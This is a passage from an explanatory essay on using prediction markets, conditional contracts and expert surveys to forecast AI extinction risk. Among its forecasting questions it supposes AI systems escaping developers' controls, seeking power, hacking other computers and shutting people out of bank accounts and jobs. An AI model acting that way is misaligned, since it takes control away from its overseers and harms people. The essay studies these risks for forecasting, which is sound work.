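Extinction also affects contracts on other events, because a trader who has died can neither collect winnings nor regret losses. Let X be extinction before a contract on event E settles. A dollar is worth nothing if X happens, and we can set its value at 1 if it doesn't. The average value of a dollar is then 1 − P(X), and its average value if E happens is 1 − P(X|E), where P(X|E) means the probability of X given E. Putting these into the formula gives a break-even price of

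P(E) × (1 − P(X|E)) / (1 − P(X))

By Bayes' rule, this equals P(E | not X), the chance of E if humanity survives. Someone who cares only about futures in which they can spend the money should bet as if survival were certain.

Suppose a contract asks whether China will invade Taiwan by the end of the year, and the true chance is 9%. A trader puts the risk that AI causes extinction before then at 3%. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an invasion would probably slow AI down, and the trader thinks it would cut the risk to 0.2%. The break-even price is

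9 × 0.998 / 0.97 = 9.26 cents

The trader should be willing to pay slightly more than 9 cents, because invasion is more common among the futures with survivors. The effect cannot be large when P(X) is small. Even if an invasion removed all risk of extinction, the price would rise only to 9 / 0.97 = 9.28 cents. The effect could be larger over a longer period. If a ten-year contract had a 20% chance of paying, and the risk of extinction were 30% overall but 10% if the event happened, the break-even price would be 25.7 cents.

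The argument depends heavily on timing, because the formula counts only extinction before settlement. A safety law passed this year might prevent a disaster in 2035, but a contract on the law would have paid out long before then, so its price needs no adjustment for that disaster. Similarly, if an invasion began in March and the world ended in November, holders of Yes could collect in March and still have time to spend the money.

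The direction of the effect is also often unclear. An invasion of Taiwan might slow down AI, but it might also lead to nuclear war. If the trader thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 3% to 5%, the break-even price would fall to 8.81 cents. Two people who agree on the 9% and the overall risk could still adjust the price in opposite directions. A safety law is just as ambiguous, because it could be a sign of a cautious government or of one frightened by how dangerous AI had become.

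Even when the direction of the effect is clear, the effect is usually smaller than trading costs. The adjustment in the Taiwan example is about a quarter of a cent, well below Kalshi's average fee of just over a cent. Most traders probably put the risk of extinction this year far below 3%, which would make the effect on the market price even smaller.

The formula also treats extinction like a refund, but traders can't spend money before the end if it is locked in a bet. Someone who would otherwise spend that money should pay at most 8.98 cents for Yes, because the chance that E happens and humanity survives is 8.98%. They should buy No only if it costs less than 88.02 cents, which means Yes must trade above 11.98 cents. Between those two Yes prices, they should make neither bet. This 3-cent gap equals the 3% risk of extinction and is more than ten times the 0.26-cent adjustment. Fear of extinction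 is therefore more likely to keep people out of a market than to shift its price.

Working backwards from the price of a Taiwan contract to the market's estimate of extinction risk would require a very precise value for P(E) from some other source. Suppose the price is 9.26 cents and P(X|E) is known to be 0.2%.

| Independent estimate of P(E) | Implied P(X) |
|---|---|
| 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 9.0% | 3.0% |
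| 9.3% | −0.2%, which is impossible |

Nobody can estimate the chance of an invasion to within half a percentage point, so a wide range of extinction risks would fit the same price. More contracts would not narrow that range, because each adds its own unknown P(E) and P(X|E).

### Bets paid in advance

A bet on extinction can work if the person who expects to survive pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that humans don't control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date. Yudkowsky can therefore spend the $100 even if he is right about extinction, and Caplan can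 collect if the world survives.

Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan, who thinks the disaster extremely unlikely, sees the agreement mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. For Yudkowsky, it is like a loan at 5.5% that he need not repay if the world ends. But nobody would have to repay a bank in that case either, so someone who can borrow at a lower rate has no financial reason to take the bet, however pessimistic they are.

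Suppose neither side has a better offer and both discount future money by 2% a year. Caplan's $100 is then worth $129 in 2030, and the bet breaks even if the chance of survival is 129/200, or 65%. Accepting it would suggest that Yudkowsky puts the risk above 35% and Caplan puts it below, but not by how much. Even this is uncertain, because Yudkowsky had another motive. According to the terms, he was trying to save the world by exploiting the "amazing bet-winning abilities" of Caplan, who had never lost a public bet.

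Nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan for nine years. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn then took $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. Colbourn is in effect paying interest of more than 18% a year above inflation. A bank loan would probably have been cheaper, so the bet is easier to understand as a public statement than as a way to raise money. Colbourn had already made a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*. He told the other bettor that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. The other bettor put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Both could accept the same terms, so we can infer little about either estimate from them.

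Caplan argues that people who truly expected doom would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who does. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but less so to someone who puts the risk at 20%. At a real interest rate of 5%, a $100 loan costs about $122 to repay after four years. With an 80% chance of having to repay it, the expected cost is about $97. The borrower therefore gains about $3 on average for every $100 borrowed, but has an 80% chance of ending up heavily in debt.

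Bets paid in advance also depend on trust. Pessimists who set aside enough to repay get little benefit from the money, and those who spend it may be unable to repay. Exchanges avoid this risk by holding both stakes until the bet is settled, but holding the pessimist's stake would leave the pessimist with no extra money to spend. To offer such bets, an exchange would have to lend to strangers without security. The bets will therefore probably remain private agreements between people who know each other's reputations, and a few private agreements cannot produce a market price.

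### Refuge tickets, near misses and smaller disasters

Robin Hanson has suggested trading something that would be worth more than money in a disaster. People could buy and sell tickets to a refuge built to survive the disaster, and ticket prices would rise when people became more worried. If a place in the refuge were worth $1 million to someone in a disaster and nothing otherwise, that person should pay up to $10,000 for a ticket at a 1% risk. Nobody knows what a place would be worth, but comparing the prices of different tickets could make that unnecessary. If a ticket valid only for disasters before 2030 cost a fifth as much as one valid until 2040, buyers would seem to think that a fifth of the risk comes before 2030.

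For AI, a low ticket price could mean that buyers think a disaster is unlikely, or that they think a hostile AI would get into the refuge. The forum post *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* objects more generally that people who overestimate the risk keep losing money on tickets they never use, while people who underestimate it lose nothing unless a disaster comes and the refuge works and admits ticket holders. Trading would therefore gradually take money away from pessimists, whether or not they were right.

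The post suggests betting on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a war involving nuclear powers, or accidents in biological laboratories. People survive these events and they happen repeatedly, so both optimists and pessimists lose money when they are wrong. For AI, one could bet on how often a system escapes its developers' controls without causing serious harm. It is difficult to infer the chance of a catastrophe from near misses, because a series of minor escapes could mean that a major one is coming, or it could frighten developers into preventing it.

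A market with a lower death threshold has the same problem as an extinction market if most disasters that meet the threshold would kill everyone. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to occur within three months. It stood at 5% with seven traders. A commenter objected that AI would usually kill everyone in such a case, so the market measures the chance that AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold still works. If the chance of such a disaster were 6%, and 5 of those 6 points were extinction, the survival formula would give a break-even price of 1/95, or about 1%. A market on a much smaller disaster, with perhaps a thousand deaths, would largely avoid this problem but reveal less about the risk of extinction.

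### Settling without the outcome

Another approach is to pay traders according to someone's later judgement of the risk. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, traders predict what probability experts in 2100 will think people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The market's creator plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences available. The market stood at 38% with 17 traders. As commenters noted, hindsight will affect the answers, and the poll can take place only if humanity survives. Survivors will probably know of reasons why things went well, and may underestimate how close humanity came to disaster. Also, at 4% interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 5 cents today.

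Manifold's *If humanity survives this century*, which only three people have traded, tries to correct for the fact that its experts will already know humanity survived. Experts will describe their view of humanity's chance of survival with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters work roughly like counts of successes and failures, so an expert who chooses 3 and 2 is giving humanity a 3/5, or 60%, chance. The market then subtracts one success for the survival the expert already knows about, leaving 2 and 2, or 50%. This correction is sensible, but it can't remove what the experts have learned about why humanity survived.

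Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs the outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability, and the final forecast then stands in for the truth. The last few participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one and loses money for moving it away. If the previous forecast was p, a participant's own is q and the final one is r, the payment is proportional to

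r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the forecast is 10%, a participant raises it to 20%, and the market later ends at 25%. If the payment is $100 times the formula, the participant earns about $8.50. Raising the forecast to 25% would have earned the maximum, about $9.20. If the market had ended at 10% instead, the participant would have lost about $3.70. Because the market can end within days, participants can be paid without having to wait for AGI or survive it.

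Participants might try to mislead whoever makes the final forecast, so Srinivasan and colleagues pay only those who forecast far enough from the end. By the end, enough other people have added information that one false forecast has little influence. They proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Copying is unattractive as a group strategy because nobody earns anything if everyone repeats the previous forecast.

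The proof assumes that participants are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, and have private evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. These conditions are unlikely to hold for AI risk, because people begin with very different views and much of their evidence comes from the same papers and the same few companies. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theory of ordinary prediction markets needs almost the same assumptions. But in an ordinary market, people whose shared assumptions are wrong eventually lose money. A self-resolving market would pay them for agreeing with each other, so if they all began with the same mistaken view of AI risk, the payments would not correct it.

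## How conditional and joint contracts are built

Many of the AI questions that people most want answered are conditional. If an AI system caused a deadly accident, would Congress regulate the technology? If AGI arrives before 2030, will an American company have built it? Ordinary contracts can't answer these questions, but conditional and joint contracts can. A conditional contract is a bet on one event, which the platform refunds unless a second event, the condition, happens. Its price estimates the probability of the first event given the condition. A joint contract pays only if both events happen, and dividing its price by the price of a contract on the condition estimates the same probability.

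### Two routes to the same number

Suppose we want to know how likely Congress is to require a licence for training the largest AI models before 2030, if an AI accident kills at least 100 people before then. The table gives made-up prices, in cents, for the four possible combinations.

| | Licence law | No law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No accident | 8 | 88 | 96 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

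The joint contract on an accident and a law costs 2 cents, and a contract on an accident alone costs 4, so the chance of a law given an accident is 2/4, or 50%. Without an accident it is 8/96, or about 8%. (The difference doesn't prove that an accident would cause a law.)

A conditional contract gives the 50% directly. Someone who buys Yes at price c gains 1 − c if there is an accident and a law, loses c if there is an accident and no law, and gets c back if there is no accident. The buyer breaks even on average when

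P(accident and law) × (1 − c) = P(accident and no law) × c

With 2% on each side, c is 50 cents.

The two methods agree in theory, but division magnifies small errors. If the joint price is off by one cent, the resulting conditional price is off by one cent divided by the price of the condition.

| Price of condition | Joint price | Implied probability | If the joint price is off by one cent |
|---|---|---|---|
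| 40 cents | 20 cents | 50% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| 10 cents | 5 cents | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 4 cents | 2 cents | 50% | 25% to 75% |

If the 4-cent price could also be off by a cent, the implied probability could be anything from 20% (1/5) to 100% (3/3). On an exchange that quotes whole cents, rounding alone means a joint price of 2 cents could stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents. Even if the 4-cent price is exact, the implied probability could then be anything from 37.5% to 62.5%.

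Both methods avoid the error that arises in the price of an ordinary AGI contract when traders expect AGI to change the value of money. A trader who gives AGI a 40% chance and expects it to halve the value of a dollar should pay only 25 cents for a contract on AGI, as calculated earlier. If this trader also thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI, if built, would be built by an American company, the joint contract is worth 0.24 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 15 cents to them. Dividing 15 by 25 gives the correct 60%, because the change in the value of money lowers both prices in the same proportion, as long as it doesn't depend on who builds AGI. This doesn't work if the condition is extinction, because both contracts are then worth nothing.

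Without a joint contract, the prices of separate contracts on two events usually provide little information about the conditional probability. If a contract on an accident costs 4 cents and one on a law costs 10, the chance of both is between 0% and 4%, so the chance of a law after an accident could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The range is narrower when both events are likely. At 90 and 80 cents, the joint probability must be between 70% and 80%, which puts the conditional probability between 78% and 89%.

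The exception is when one event includes the other. An OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2027 is also an announcement before 2030, so the price of the 2027 contract is the joint price. In April 2026 the 2027 and 2030 contracts traded at 15 and 44 cents on Kalshi. Traders therefore gave a 34% chance (15/44) that an announcement would come before 2027 if it came before 2030.

### Why refunds keep traders away

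A trader who thinks a law would follow an accident 60% of the time can buy 100 conditional contracts at 50 cents for $50. The expected profit is $10 if there is an accident, but the chance of one is only 4%, so the overall expected profit is 40 cents. If the $50 is tied up for three years and could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, the trader gives up $6.24 in interest. With that lost interest included, buying is worthwhile only below about 15 cents, and selling only above about 90. Between those prices, the trader would do better not to trade, even if the market is badly wrong.

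If the platform paid 3.5% annual interest on the stake, the range of prices at which the trader should stay out would shrink to roughly 43 to 72 cents. That range is still wide because even a small annual cost is large compared with a profit that the trader has a 4% chance of making.

Refunds also delay access to profits. Suppose the price rises to 75 cents and the trader sells for $75. The trader keeps the $25 profit only if there is an accident, because otherwise the platform must undo both trades. Bailey (2025) points out in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* that a platform therefore can't let traders withdraw such profits or bet them elsewhere until it knows whether the condition has been met. At a 4% chance of an accident, the $25 has an expected value of $1.

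Bailey's alternative is to sell a separate share for each cell of the table. Traders can still make a refundable bet by combining shares. For $50, the trader in the example could buy 50 "no accident" shares at 96 cents and 100 "accident and law" shares at 2 cents.

| Outcome | 50 "no accident" shares | 100 "accident and law" shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Accident and law | $0 | $100 | $100 |
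| Accident, no law | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These payments match those from 100 conditional contracts bought at 50 cents each. But now the trader can skip the first purchase and spend only $2 on the second. If there is a 4% chance of an accident and a 60% chance that a law would follow, those shares are worth $2.40 on average. The expected profit is still 40 cents, but the lost interest falls from $6.24 to 25 cents. The trader can also sell a profit that depends on an accident instead of waiting to see whether one happens.

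The cheaper bet also depends on the chance of an accident. If that chance is really 3%, the shares are worth only $1.80, and the trader loses money on average despite being right about Congress.

Someone might also know that an accident would make a law much more likely, without knowing how likely a law is in either case. In the comments on the post, Bailey suggests a trade for such a person, provided they trust the market's price for the condition. The trader buys Yes on a law if there is an accident and No on a law if there isn't, in inverse proportion to the chances of an accident and of no accident, which is about 25 of the first contract for each of the second. The expected profit is then the amount by which the true gap between the probabilities of a law with and without an accident exceeds the market's gap of about 42 points.

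### Conditional questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus (2023) introduced "conditional pairs", which link two existing questions, a parent and a child. Users forecast the child twice, once assuming that the parent resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No. In Metaculus's example, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would have 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child was whether the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Users gave Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus later allowed child questions about numbers and dates, such as when people will reach Mars if SpaceX does or doesn't reach orbit.

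A conditional pair can reveal disagreements that separate forecasts don't show. Two people might both give the parent and the child a 50% chance each. But one might think the child is 90% likely if the parent happens and 10% likely if it doesn't, while the other thinks the two events are unrelated.

Metaculus scores only the branch whose condition came true. Forecasters don't lock up money, so they don't lose interest on it, but they still have little incentive to think hard about an unlikely condition. A forecaster who spends an hour on a branch with a 4% chance of coming true has a 96% chance of getting no score for it.

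The conditional pairs that Metaculus presented at launch covered subjects such as China's economy, a ceasefire in Ukraine and a US debt default, but none was about risks from AI. Users can propose new pairs, which can use the site's long-running AI questions as parents or children. The site's question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI is also conditional in practice, but has only one branch.

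On Manifold, a market's creator can specify that it resolves "N/A", which reverses every trade, if a condition isn't met. In *Conditional on the following events, before 2100*, for example, users bet on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, under eight conditions. The conditions come from a Forecasting Research Institute study of which questions AI experts find most informative about catastrophic risk.

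### Combos on Kalshi and Polymarket

The exchanges sell large numbers of joint contracts, which they call combos and bookmakers call parlays, almost all to sports bettors. Kalshi began testing combos on selected American football games in September 2025 and opened them to all users about three months later, according to RotoGrinders' *Kalshi Fully Launches Combos Feature for Parlay-Style Prediction Markets*. Polymarket's offshore site followed on 10 June 2026, at the start of the football World Cup, and its US site was testing them by August (O'Boyle, 2026).

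A buyer chooses the events, called legs, and asks for a price. Polymarket's *How Combos Work* describes an auction in which professional market makers have 400 milliseconds to submit quotes. The buyer sees the best quote and has ten seconds to accept it. Sometimes the market maker then gets one more second to back out. Kalshi's *Combos* describes a similar process and warns that if no one responds to a request, there is no trade.

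A Kalshi combo pays the product of the values at which its legs settle, so the buyer gets nothing if any leg settles at $0, whereas a conditional contract refunds the buyer if its condition fails. A leg can also settle between $0 and $1. If a player never enters the game and the leg on that player settles at 70 cents, the combo pays 70 cents when all the other legs win.

A combo on an AI accident and a licence law would provide the joint price that the division method needs, but AI combos are hard to find. Kalshi names sports and entertainment among the eligible events, but not AI. Polymarket's US combos covered only sports and esports at launch, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Launches Parlay-Style Combos Ahead of Football Season*. Even if an exchange allowed an AI combo, a market maker would have to be willing to quote a price for it.

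Sports combos show how rough such prices might be. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) counted 11.4 million combo trades on Kalshi in one week of September 2026, spread over 5.76 million combinations, or about two trades each. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) found that, among Kalshi contracts with similar amounts of money at stake, the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 11.9 cents for combos and 5.1 cents for single events. If a combo with a midpoint of 20 cents has a gap of 11.9 cents, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 26 cents. With a condition at 40 cents, the implied conditional probability is between 35% and 65%. A gap that wide would make a combo useless if the condition were priced at 4 cents.

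Combos also tend to be too expensive. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 12,639 combo trades on Kalshi whose legs were separate games. Separate games are close to independent, so a fair price is roughly the product of the prices of the legs. The typical combo with two to four legs cost about that much, but the typical price was 7% too high with eight legs, 22% with ten and 31% with eleven. Few trades had that many legs. Combos priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time.

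That last result is harder to explain than the others, because a combo that costs 30 cents usually has few legs, and combos with few legs cost about what the prices of their legs implied. Moshrefi also found that the prices of the legs were accurate. The trades came from only 15 days, so the teams that people like to combine may have done unusually badly in that period. If the markup is real, it would inflate any conditional probability calculated from a combo. For example, if a combo costs 30 cents when its true chance is 24%, the joint price is 25% too high, and a conditional probability that should be 50% would come out as 62.5%.

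### Checking whether the prices fit together

Conditional prices are rarely tested against outcomes, because a branch whose condition fails never produces one. But we can check immediately whether they are consistent with each other. The overall probability of an event Y is an average of its two branches, weighted by the chance of the condition X:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y if X) + (1 − P(X)) × P(Y if not X)

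P(Y) must therefore lie between the two conditional probabilities. In the accident example, the overall 10% chance of a law lies between 8% and 50%. For the Metaculus pair, any overall probability of Alphabet's decline outside the range from 44% to 56% would have been inconsistent with the two conditional forecasts.

The Manifold market on AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people has four pairs of branches.

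| Condition | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| An AI system is shut down for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| AI causes "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| An AI catastrophe before 2050 meets an insufficient response | 66% | 4% (see below) |

All the branches are about the same event, so one value of P(Y) must fit every pair. The revenue pair requires it to be at most 13% and the shutdown pair requires it to be at least 13%, so it must be exactly 13%. That requires revenue to be certain to keep doubling and a shutdown for power-seeking to have no chance of happening. Even allowing for rounding, traders would have to be at least 87% sure that revenue will keep doubling and at least 97% sure that no such shutdown will happen before 2050. Probably no one holds this combination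 of views.

The fourth pair can't be used for this check because its second branch is conditional on a catastrophe with an adequate response, which leaves out the possibility of no catastrophe. P(Y) could therefore lie outside the range from 4% to 66% without contradiction.

Other forecasts don't fit well either. Metaculus users gave the same event a 2% chance, which is lower than the probability in every branch on Manifold. Manifold's own 14% for AI wiping out humanity is too high to be consistent with the revenue pair. Extinction would also leave fewer than 5,000 people, so P(Y) should be at least 14%.

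This is weak evidence of what people believe, because the conditional market had only two traders and a volume of 230 units of play money. One person could have set most of the prices without comparing them with each other.

In a busier market, traders could profit from such inconsistencies. Suppose a separate market put P(Y) at 20%, while the revenue branches stayed at 13% and 5%. A trader could buy Yes in both branches for 18 cents and No in the separate market for 80 cents. If revenue keeps doubling, the platform refunds the 5 cents and either the 13-cent Yes or the No pays $1, so the trader gets back $1.05. If revenue doesn't keep doubling, the refund is 13 cents and the total is $1.13. The profit is at least 7 cents on 98 cents, but the trader may have to wait until 2100 for it, and probably wouldn't live to collect it in the outcome where fewer than 5,000 people are left.

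A joint contract should never be worth more than its cheapest leg, because two events can't both happen more often than the less likely one does. Rana and colleagues requested quotes on Kalshi for 33 combos that each paired a basketball game with a tennis match. Thirteen of the quotes were higher than the price of the cheaper leg. Anyone who accepted one would have done better to buy that leg alone, which costs less and wins at least as often. The quotes were market makers' offers to sell, so other traders couldn't profit by selling at the same price. All 33 quotes were also above the product of the two legs' prices, whereas Moshrefi found that completed two-leg trades were priced close to it, perhaps because buyers turn down the worst quotes.

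### Markets over many linked events

Hanson's solution to incoherent prices was to run a single market over every combination of outcomes. His market scoring rule, described earlier for one question, works the same way for several. A market on two questions has four shares, like the table for the accident and the law, and a market on M questions has 2^M. Every conditional, joint and ordinary price is calculated from the prices of these shares, so the prices can't contradict each other.

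Information also spreads automatically between questions. Suppose someone bets the price of an accident up from 4 to 8 cents without changing the conditional probabilities. The price of a law then rises by itself, from 10 cents to

0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 8.3 = 11.7 cents

If all combinations start out equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most b × M × ln 2, the same as with M separate markets. With b at $100, the sponsor of a market linking 20 AI questions could lose at most about $1,386. A sponsor who ran a separate four-outcome market for each of the 190 possible pairs would risk about $26,300 on the pairs alone, because the sponsor would pay for the same information many times.

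Prices are hard to calculate because each additional question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 combinations, and to quote a price for two events both happening, a computer must add up the 262,144 in which they do. That is easy, but 100 questions have about 10^30 combinations. Shortcuts exist for some patterns of bets but not in general. Moshrefi and colleagues cite a proof that exact pricing is "#P-hard" even if people can bet only on pairs of events. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, for which no one knows a method that is fast in every case.

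One way around this is to assume that each event depends directly on only a few others. A Bayesian network is a diagram of such dependencies. In a chain of 20 yes-or-no questions where each depends directly only on the one before, 39 probabilities determine every price, one for the first question and two for each of the other 19. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012) explains that using such a network can greatly reduce the computation, especially if the network is simple. But a bet that directly connects the first question with the last doesn't fit the chain. The market must either refuse such bets or add links, and with enough links the calculation becomes slow again.

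Researchers at George Mason University, including Hanson, built public forecasting sites on this principle. DAGGRE ran from 2011 to 2013, and its successor SciCast, a science and technology site, ran until 2015. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for both. Users could assume answers to some questions and then forecast another, and the sites updated the related probabilities. The sites also had to calculate how much each user could risk across all combinations of outcomes. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) and *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2014) cover this calculation. The projects mainly showed that computers could handle trading on hundreds of questions, many of them linked, which doesn't mean the conditional forecasts were accurate.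 People used points instead of trading on an open exchange, and no commercial platform adopted the design.

Two recent proposals aim to make combo markets practical. One, by Rana and colleagues, would store one number for each event and one for each pair, or 210 numbers for 20 events, and learn how events are related from the combos people buy. In their simulations, this worked better than any other method that didn't use the true probabilities, but only if people traded combos. When informed traders bet only on single events, it did worst of all. It would therefore be difficult to start with AI questions, which have little combo trading to learn from.

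Pairwise probabilities can also miss relationships among three or more events. Suppose the US and China each have a 50% chance of restricting AI, independently, and the lead in AI changes hands if and only if exactly one of them does. Any two of these three events are independent. A model built only from pairwise probabilities could therefore give a 12.5% chance to both countries restricting AI and the lead changing hands, which is impossible.

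Moshrefi and colleagues keep a separate market for each combination that people trade, but base its prices on those of the smaller combinations within it. They tested this by replaying the trades from 83 basketball games on Kalshi. A market maker with unconnected markets would have lost $174,050, while theirs would have earned $31. A replay can't show how people would have traded if they had seen different prices, but the size of the gap suggests that sharing information between markets saves the market maker a lot of money.

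### Arbitrage between related contracts

On today's exchanges, the prices of related contracts are consistent only if traders make them so through arbitrage, which means buying a set of contracts for less than it is certain to pay. In the comments on Bailey's post, someone who runs trading software on Manifold explained how to keep a four-share market in line with separate markets on its two events. "Accident and law", "accident and no law" and "no accident" cover every possibility, so together they must be worth $1. There are four such sets of three, and the software buys any set that costs less than $1.

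*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much traders earned this way on Polymarket, in markets ending between April 2024 and April 2025. To find linked markets, the researchers sorted them by topic and end date, then asked a language model to list every combination of outcomes that could occur in each pair. For example, suppose one market is on which of two parties will win a state, and another has four ranges for the winning margin. If the markets were unrelated, there would be eight combinations, but only four are possible because each range is for a win by a particular party.

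The markets on the 2024 US elections formed 46,360 pairs. The model marked 1,576 as linked, an automatic check reduced these to 374, and Saguillo and colleagues confirmed 13 by hand. Most of the rejected pairs had a looser connection, such as one market on who would win a swing state and another on who would win the presidency. The researchers then searched 86 million bids for accounts that had bought or sold matching positions within a short time.

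| Source of profit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yes and No on the same outcome not adding up to $1 | About $10.6 million |
| Outcomes of the same event not adding up to $1 | About $29.0 million |
| Linked events | About $95,000 |

The total was about $39.6 million, and linked events contributed less than 0.25% of it. Some of the rest may not have been deliberate arbitrage, because someone who buys Yes at 40 cents, changes their mind after a price swing and buys No at 50 cents has also locked in a profit.

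The $95,000 doesn't show that prices of related events were nearly consistent, because there were few linked pairs to exploit and the opportunities mostly appeared when little money was available to trade, with an average maximum profit of around $100. The study also counted only strict logical links, and most "if" questions about AI involve looser ones. Arbitrage can stop "AGI before 2027" from costing more than "AGI before 2028". But if a market prices a licence law at 50% after an accident and the true chance is 20%, no combination of contracts guarantees a profit. To correct the price, a trader has to know enough about Congress to bet against the law, and then tie up money in a contract that depends on an accident that will probably never happen.

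## Which nearer events say most about long-run AI risk

Nobody can score a forecast about human extinction by 2100 for decades, if ever, but a question about 2030 will soon have an answer. Conditional forecasts can identify which nearer questions are informative about the long-run risk, because forecasters estimate in advance how much each possible answer would change their forecast for 2100.

### Value of information

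Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that, by 2030, a company will have to shut down an AI system that has started hacking other computers. The forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 34% if this happens and 8% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then

0.1 × 34% + 0.9 × 8% = 10.6%

A shutdown would raise the forecast by 23.4 percentage points, and the absence of one would lower it by 2.6. The value of information is how far the forecast should move on average, in either direction:

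0.1 × 23.4 + 0.9 × 2.6 = 4.7 points

The two halves of the sum are equal, because consistent forecasters can't expect the news to raise or lower their forecast on average. Even a shocking event has little value of information if it is very unlikely. If a shutdown had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the average movement would be only about 0.05 points.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, used a logarithmic version. If an answer moves a forecast from p to q, the size of the change is

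q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the example, this is 0.196 for a shutdown and 0.0039 for no shutdown. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.023. In Hanson's market, with b at $100, a trader who alone knew whether there would be a shutdown would expect to make about $2.30 by betting on extinction.

The researchers then divide by the value of learning the truth about extinction, which is 0.338 for someone who initially puts extinction at 10.6%. The shutdown question therefore scores 6.8% of the maximum. Without this step, every question would score close to zero for sceptics. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% is already nearly certain it won't happen, so even learning the truth would probably tell them little they didn't expect.

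### The Conditional Trees study

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, the study's definition of extinction. Then they named events that would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 or 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions and drew 75 questions from the interviews.

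Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers, along with colleagues' guesses about what experts worried about AI would say, to choose questions for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. The popular questions included whether AI would make a full-length film from a prompt and whether a language model would beat a leading grandmaster at chess.

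Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Eleven experts also took a shorter survey, with four to six of them answering each question. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum. (Several of these questions became conditions in the Manifold market described earlier.)

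| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without any human intending it, and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
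| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, specialists think that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will become cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI spending is huge, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention to safety | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (the best of the popular questions) | 0.28% | Not asked |

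The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The superforecasters mostly preferred questions about visible harm, while the experts learned more from questions about alignment. The experts also learned much more from questions about 2050 and 2070 than from questions about 2030.

The two groups can also draw opposite conclusions from the same answer. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of the risk by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, probably because they would infer that there was no AGI at all. Faulty test problems, rather than alignment, could also determine the answer to the experts' favourite question, because an aligned AGI must score 90% on APPS, the programming benchmark that may delay the resolution of Metaculus's question on general AI.

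### One forecaster out of eight

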